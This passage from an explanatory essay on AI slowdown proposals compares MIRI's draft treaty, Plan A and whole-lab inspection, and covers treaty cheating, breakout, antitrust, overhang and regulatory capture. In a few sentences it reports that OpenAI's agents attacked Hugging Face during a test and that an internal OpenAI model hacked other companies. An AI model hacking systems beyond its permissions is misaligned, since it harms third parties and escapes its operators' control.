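Whistleblowers could reveal what inspectors miss, and MIRI's draft would offer them and their families asylum. Suppose a secret project has 500 staff, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is over 99%.

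The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good reason to distrust that figure. Its true size stayed secret for years even though it employed tens of thousands of people. People in a secret programme do not decide independently whether to reveal it, because the same loyalty and fear of punishment affect them all.

### Three designs

MIRI's draft would stop frontier development. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Companies could keep using their existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

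These numbers have become dated since November 2025. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, 10²⁴ FLOP can now train a model about as capable as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then, the amount the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A technical body could lower the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it.

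The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). After several shocks like the arrival of Claude Mythos, an American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. The two countries move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres, where each can audit the other. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans while AI models work on alignment.

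The project thinks China would agree partly because it is behind and would gain from being held level with the United States. The deal is harder to sell in Washington for the same reason, and MIRI concedes that its own draft would give up the American lead.

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose "whole-lab inspection", which governments could begin much sooner. The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of every job run on a company's chips, and could question staff. Most AI companies already log this information, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so the inspectors would mainly need permission to see the records.

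| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Enough political will; no particular event | Repeated AI crises in the late 2020s | A political shock that both countries feel |
| **Limits** | Ban on large training runs and on research towards superintelligence | A shared capability ceiling that rises, then a pause near the top human level | Adjustable, such as a ban on fully automated AI research or limits on post-training |
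| **Enforcement** | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Audits of nearly all chips, so that each country would notice if the other broke the deal | Inspectors; if a country refuses them, export controls or sabotage |
| **Duration** | Unlimited, possibly decades | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment takes longer | Not fixed; perhaps many years |

Countries might start with whole-lab inspection to check compliance with a temporary deal while engineers built the monitoring equipment for Plan A. Alexander thinks building it would take one to two years. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, and would accept either Plan A or MIRI's draft as the result of the negotiations.

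### Could a country cheat without detection?

Sceptics of a deal argue that China could cheat without anyone noticing. They say governments would refuse monitoring that exposed their secrets, and that monitoring that protects secrets is not yet secure. A determined state could steal the cryptographic keys from a monitored chip, or alter its data with a laser, to make a training run look like ordinary use.

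Choussat and Khoja reply that nobody has to rely on such equipment if inspectors can see everything. They compare this with the two decades when American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted nuclear warheads by hand. I think their argument holds for companies that inspectors can enter.

 A company could hardly hide a large training run from people who were reading its logs and walking around its data centres.

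The comparison with warheads is weaker on secrecy, because inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build them, but would learn a great deal from reading an AI company's code. Choussat and Khoja answer that these secrets leak anyway, through departing staff, published research and spying. That is partly true, but the leading companies still know things their rivals don't, and the United States would have more to lose from sharing them.

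Inspectors inside a company also can't see a laboratory that the government has hidden elsewhere. To detect one, whole-lab inspection depends on counting chips, as the other two designs do. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had the equivalent of two million H100s, the missing 1.5% would equal 30,000 H100s, which by MIRI's figures could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours.

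The risk from a small secret project depends on the agreement. Under MIRI's halt, even a small project could take the lead because everyone else would have stopped. Under Plan A, it would have to overtake legal models that kept improving. Plan A calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

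That estimate depends on algorithms improving slowly. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after about four years the hidden chips could do what all of the country's chips can do now. A secret project would probably improve its algorithms more slowly, since it would have few chips for experiments.

A more basic weakness of MIRI's draft is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The draft allows surprise inspections within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country, but only if every member of its executive council agrees, and those two countries would be the council's only members at first. A refusal would look suspicious, but an innocent government might also refuse in order to protect a military site.

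Alexander calls Plan A "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that both sides would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. He adds that monitoring can detect violations but can't give a country a reason to keep complying when its leaders or its relative power change.

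### When an agreement breaks down

Breakout is an attempt to build superintelligence before other countries can stop it, and it is easier if countries keep their chips. If a country expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, within 12 days at the speed MIRI assumes. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, but a government planning a breakout would be unlikely to give it.

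The longer an agreement lasts, the larger the possible jump in capabilities when it ends. If capabilities stood still for five years while the stock of chips tripled annually, there would be 243 times as many chips, and companies could use them all for AI research as soon as the limits ended. Chip sales would probably grow more slowly under a halt, but companies would still want chips to run existing models.

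MIRI's draft would let the council limit chip production. If the stock of chips grew by 20% a year, it would be only 2.5 times as large after five years, but people would have less computing power for harmless uses. Destroying the chips and closing the factories would give the most warning, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would lose most of the AI they already use.

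MIRI also mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and hardware that stops working unless several countries keep renewing its licence. Either could deter a breakout. But a hacker could misuse a switch, and a government could threaten to withhold a licence during an unrelated dispute. The two superpowers could also keep their chips in other countries, which could seize them after a breakout, but this would give those countries leverage over both.

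The draft agreement permits cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres as a last resort, even in countries that never joined. MIRI cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate. A strike based on mistaken intelligence could start the kind of war the agreement was meant to make less likely, and the threat of strikes would give governments another reason to hide their chips.

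Plan A lets capabilities rise during the agreement, so they could jump less when it ends. But the models would be more dangerous if the deal collapsed halfway. Alexander considers collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly. He points out that Russia suspended the last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore wants the two countries in an AI deal to get what they need from it within a decade or two. MIRI's draft has no end date, which protects against ending the agreement too soon but leaves more time for something to go wrong.

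### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. After Amodei's September essay, Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Chinese officials called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said confrontation and malicious competition would "serve no one's interests". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, so Beijing may have been objecting to that claim as much as to the idea of slowing down.

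Less than two weeks later, Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, often called a hotline, and established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The Chinese State Council's text closely matches the American one, except that it calls the technology AI instead of "super intelligence".

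Before the summit, US and Chinese officials discussed warning each other early about possible threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A hotline could be valuable if an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. But it wouldn't limit AI development or verify that either country was keeping to a limit. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. MIRI lists hotlines among the steps governments could take now to prepare for one.

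Xi sounded more cautious about AI than Trump did. He said that it must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). The remark doesn't commit China to anything, but it is compatible with what the Foreign Ministry said, because Chinese officials can want AI kept under human control and still suspect that an American proposal to slow it down is meant to keep China behind.

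### Who writes the rules?

Amodei would begin with democratic countries, which would coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with one another and keep those chips from adversaries. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) replies that a virus designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders. Ryan argues that the coalition's inspectors would have no access to the countries they trusted least, where they would need it most, and that countries excluded from writing the rules would have little reason to follow them. Ryan would instead start a process in the United Nations General Assembly and give a central role to the countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks, many of which are poor.

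A coalition could still settle common limits for most of the leading companies and test ways of checking compliance before anyone negotiated with Beijing. But if it also withheld chips from China, it would look to Chinese officials like the containment they already complain about. A General Assembly process would be fairer but probably much slower, and it could succeed only if the United States and China both wanted it to.

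The designs that include China are stronger on reach than on legitimacy. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China hold vetoes, and other countries can join the council only with their consent. In Plan A, other countries follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, but have little real say. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to sign. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

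## Could attempts to control the pace make things worse?

A deal with China would ease the fear of losing to a foreign rival, but limits on AI development could also do harm at home. Critics predict some harms that would come from any effective limit and others that would come only from a badly designed one.

### Progress that arrives all at once

While a law limits training, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. If developers can't use them, the unused chips and ideas build up into what people in the field call an overhang. Developers could then use all of it as soon as the limit ended.

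In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably do harm insofar as it made sudden improvements in AI more likely. Belrose finds such jumps very frightening. They would give safety researchers less time to study the new models, and society less time to get used to them, than steady progress would.

The size of the jump depends on what the law limits. Suppose that each year the compute available for the largest training run triples, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive. Without a limit, effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows ninefold a year. The table shows what various two-year limits would do.

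| Limit | Growth in effective compute over the two years | Jump when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81-fold | None |
| Ban on new training runs | None | 81-fold, or two years of normal progress |
| Fixed cap on training compute, then no cap | 9-fold | 9-fold, or one year of normal progress |
| Fixed cap, which then rises sixfold a year | 9-fold | None |

With the rising cap, developers would catch up in about three years, and progress during that time would be about 30% faster than normal. The 81-fold jump is probably an overestimate even for a complete ban, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train models.

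There is little evidence about how large such jumps would be. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a search for historical cases of rapid catch-up growth after a pause, which found no clear example, according to PulseAugur's automated summary, *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*. That is only mildly reassuring. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog points out that progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so a pause leaves little to catch up on. During an AI pause, however, compute would keep getting cheaper.

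OpenAI's pretraining loss fell suddenly in early 2026, possibly because delayed improvements arrived together. If so, this may be the closest example of a jump after a delay, and such jumps can happen without any law causing the delay. But capability indices showed no comparable break, so a jump in pretraining may not produce an equal jump in what models can do.

The limits companies and researchers proposed in late 2026 would leave a smaller backlog than a pause. When a 90-day waiting period ended, researchers would get access to models at most 90 days newer than the ones they already had. Lifting a 15% cap on research compute would be riskier, because a company could immediately more than quadruple its research compute. A government could avoid this jump by raising the cap in steps.

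Belrose also expected alignment research to stagnate during a pause, with plausible but false theories becoming widely accepted because researchers would have no evidence to test them against. This is a serious objection to stopping all work on advanced models, but a weaker one to limits that let researchers keep experimenting.

### Losing the investors

Frontier companies buy chips partly with money from investors who expect better models later. A long halt would undermine that expectation. The companies could keep selling their existing models, but open-weight models are only months behind, and customers would have less and less reason to pay extra. Safety research could shrink, since these companies pay for much of it.

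Restarting AI development after a halt could be slow. The first American nuclear reactors begun from scratch in more than 30 years, at Vogtle in Georgia, entered service about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the industry had lost much of its experience of building them. AI companies could also lose their specialists if a halt lasted for years.

The evidence from 2026 concerns much shorter delays. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay and 14-day trial, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. Customers may be more nervous than investors. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier pledges had worried some of their start-up customers.

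A compute allocation cap should worry investors less than a halt would, but any limit that slows capabilities will delay some future products, and investors will eventually notice. People who want frontier research to stop would welcome less investment.

A hardware overhang and a loss of investment can't both be at their worst, because unused chips keep piling up only while someone is paying for them. Ideas cost less than chips, so they could accumulate even in a shrinking industry.

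### Rules that suit the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Large companies can benefit even from strict rules, because small rivals find it harder to afford compliance. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) quotes critics who worry that a slowdown would also consolidate the leaders' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

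Karpf thinks Amodei sincerely worries about AI but puts Anthropic's commercial ambitions first. He argues that all the proposals in Amodei's September essay would benefit Anthropic. For example, a law requiring outside testing would force rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already follows. Karpf expects the company to revise any proposal that hinders its business.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator earning a fifth as much would probably apply for one. If people with a stake in Anthropic paid evaluators enough to prevent this, the evaluators would depend on the success of the company they were checking. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

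Other writers also see a business motive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions may not have been the best way to attract investors when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies may be sincere but thinks extra time would also help them strategically.

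Some evidence counts against the purely selfish reading. Anthropic has asked for a compute threshold that it expects to affect it more than most of its rivals, and it delayed its own pretraining without waiting for anyone else. The Trump administration's objections also conflict, since strict rules might protect the leading companies or bankrupt them but are unlikely to do both. Officials called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption an attempt to protect their market position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But Trump had asked why the companies wanted regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

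A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. DuPont came to support controls on CFCs when it expected to sell the replacements, and the controls still protected the ozone layer. Legislators can ask whether a proposed rule would restrain the company that suggested it and whether a smaller competitor could comply.

Governments can protect small companies by applying rules to large developers instead of to every model above a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal for rules triggered by a company's characteristics. New York's law already applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would escape a revenue test, so spending on research might be a better trigger. But the more small developers a law exempts, the more likely it is to miss one that builds something dangerous.

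Karpf's preferred remedy is stronger public enforcement. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. His criticism therefore concerns who would control AI development, and it offers little support for having no control at all.

### A power that officials could abuse

A government with the power to stop dangerous models can also use it against a model the president dislikes. For example, outsiders could not rule out a political motive for the Commerce Department's unexplained letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

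Some proposals would give the state far more control than a power to block releases would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the US government will eventually need to bar private companies from working on transformative AI and develop it in an "AGI Manhattan Project". This might make slowing down easier, because one project would replace several competitors. But the same officials would then control both the pace of AI development and the most powerful models. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, contrasts Aschenbrenner's proposal with the "defensive acceleration" proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wants to avoid a closed and centralised future.

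Companies could also end up with too much power over AI. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that critics of Amodei's position on open-weight models considered concentration of power the real danger. It adds that an open Chinese model had helped Hugging Face fend off OpenAI's agents. If regulators or companies kept such models from the public to prevent misuse, defenders could lose useful tools.

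Leaving companies free to race could also concentrate power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that a company that automated its research could develop internal models increasingly far ahead of everyone else's. The company might then gain a large economic advantage, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion. Government evaluators embedded in the company would at least know what models it had.

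The best reply to the fear of abuse is that the US government already has great power over AI companies and few rules for using it. A statute could limit the reasons for blocking a model, require officials to publish their evidence and let the company appeal to a court. Independent experts could assess the danger before an official decided. A determined president might still find a way to punish an enemy, but the enemy would have a stronger case in court.

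### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei conceded in September that some of the coordination he wanted between companies would be "legally challenging". Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition.

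Under US antitrust law, improving safety may not justify an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. An agreement to hold back technology can also be illegal. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had described their cooperation as a way to develop the controls, and they settled the case.

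The table gives a rough idea of the antitrust risk in different ways of slowing down.

| Action | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Very low |
| Companies share ways to prevent dangerous behaviour | Low, if they share no commercial plans |
| Companies adopt a common testing standard | Moderate, especially if it excludes rivals |
| Companies agree on a maximum speed of progress | High |
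| Companies obey a speed limit set by federal law | Very low |

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They also cite the July employee statement as an earlier sign of it.

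The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their case is weakest on whether the companies agreed to anything. Executives who praise a proposal have not necessarily promised to follow it, and Amodei was openly asking for government help. The case would be stronger if the companies had then adopted the same delays. But even a weak suit could discourage cooperation, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

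Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that the government need not take part in companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to create one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it.

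The companies also seem to have asked for more than the waiver Amodei described. Law360 reports that they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and think companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller says the available routes differ in how much protection and oversight they offer.

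In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented a range of experts' views on the question. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the Department of Justice or the FTC. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one would consider an exemption. The Chamber did not name the experts or count their answers, so the paper is useful as a collection of arguments but not as a poll.

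The Justice Department could offer guidance in a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the department and the FTC are also revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which date from 2000. But guidance doesn't prevent customers from suing. Companies would need Congress to act to get full protection, and if Congress was willing to do that, it could set the speed limit itself. Officials and voters would then have some say in the limit, and companies would not need to negotiate it in private.

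### Adapting society instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think people pay too much attention to the speed of AI capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the timing of most effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, a model might find a promising drug quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. They would therefore look for ways to speed up drug testing. To deal with AI's dangers, they would put much more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

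In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Research may also be harder to automate than coding. In an experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. Narayanan adds that many companies already have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster.

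Adoption isn't slow everywhere. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. Some dangers also don't depend on adoption. Slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals and banks did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during a test, though better defences might have.

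Kapoor and colleagues disagree with people who treat slowing AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. They also object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. But they accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Society needs that time to build resilience. For example, volunteers who maintain open-source software already have thousands of reported flaws left to fix.

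Narayanan comes closer to agreeing with Amodei about research done entirely by AI. He thinks people can stay in control as long as they remain a bottleneck somewhere in the process, and that full recursive self-improvement could remove that bottleneck. He considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. A waiting period before companies use new models in AI research is one way to act on this, although Narayanan is far less convinced than Amodei that the danger is close.

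### Preparing before restricting

Winter and Bullock think governments should build the ability to regulate AI before deciding whether to restrict it. They call this "radical optionality" and base it on five assumptions:

1. Transformative AI might arrive within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
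4. It will eventually need some governance because of its importance to national security.
5. Capable institutions take a long time to build.

Winter and Bullock would have governments collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, develop the ability to test models, and share their findings with allies. Legislators would let regulators update legal definitions quickly, which could help when compute thresholds go out of date. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers. People who disagree about the danger could support this programme, since it would be useful whichever side turned out to be right.

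Radical optionality fits with the July statement, which called for the tools to pace AI development but not for their use yet. It conflicts with Amodei's later view that companies should already be slowing down. It also leaves the hardest decision, when to act, for later, and a government with an excellent testing agency could still wait too long.

IFP proposes making that decision in advance with an if-then rule. Officials and companies would specify which kinds of automated AI research might cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, safety research or resilience. AI could still improve much faster than it does now, and people would get more use out of existing models.

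IFP makes 23 recommendations for preparing such a system. Under these, Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. IFP has recommended increasing the center's staff to 184, and would let the center place some of them inside AI companies. The government would also develop technology for verifying agreements and require companies to report serious incidents involving their internal models. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had hacked other companies.

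IFP does not think automated research justifies limits yet. It cites a METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but also Epoch AI's finding that, as of August 2026, capabilities had not recently accelerated. Amodei and Westover would not wait for clearer evidence. IFP also wants the United States to build more data centres and power plants, which could speed up frontier research until a company crossed a threshold.

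Otherwise, IFP's proposal is close to pacing. Larsen and Dean's compute cap is also meant to move resources out of dangerous research, and both policies would need trustworthy information about how companies use their chips. Like Leicht, IFP worries that unprepared politicians might choose something crude, such as a ban on new data centres. But an if-then rule works only if officials can tell when a company has crossed the threshold, and automated research could be moving very fast by then.

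### Which objections could better design answer?

Any effective limit on AI development will lose some investment and harm some people through delay. Better design can reduce both problems, but a limit with no downside for anyone probably isn't slowing anything. The risk of abuse of power is also partly unavoidable, because someone has to enforce a binding limit and no law can guarantee that they will be honest. People who see little danger in AI therefore have good reason to oppose even a well-designed slowdown.

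Most of the other objections are to badly designed controls. Governments can reduce the risk of a jump by lifting limits gradually, and avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits themselves. They can make capture less likely by exempting small developers and paying evaluators from public funds. Kapoor and colleagues' argument about slow institutions is different. If they are right, slowing capabilities might achieve less than its supporters hope without making anything worse.

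Some of these remedies conflict. If a regulator decides when to relax a limit, officials keep a power they could abuse. If the limit expires automatically, they lose that power, but developers may be able to use the whole backlog at once. Congress could instead pass a law setting a cap that rises by a fixed amount each year until it no longer restricts anyone. That would avoid both problems, but the cap would keep rising on schedule even if models turned out more dangerous than Congress expected.
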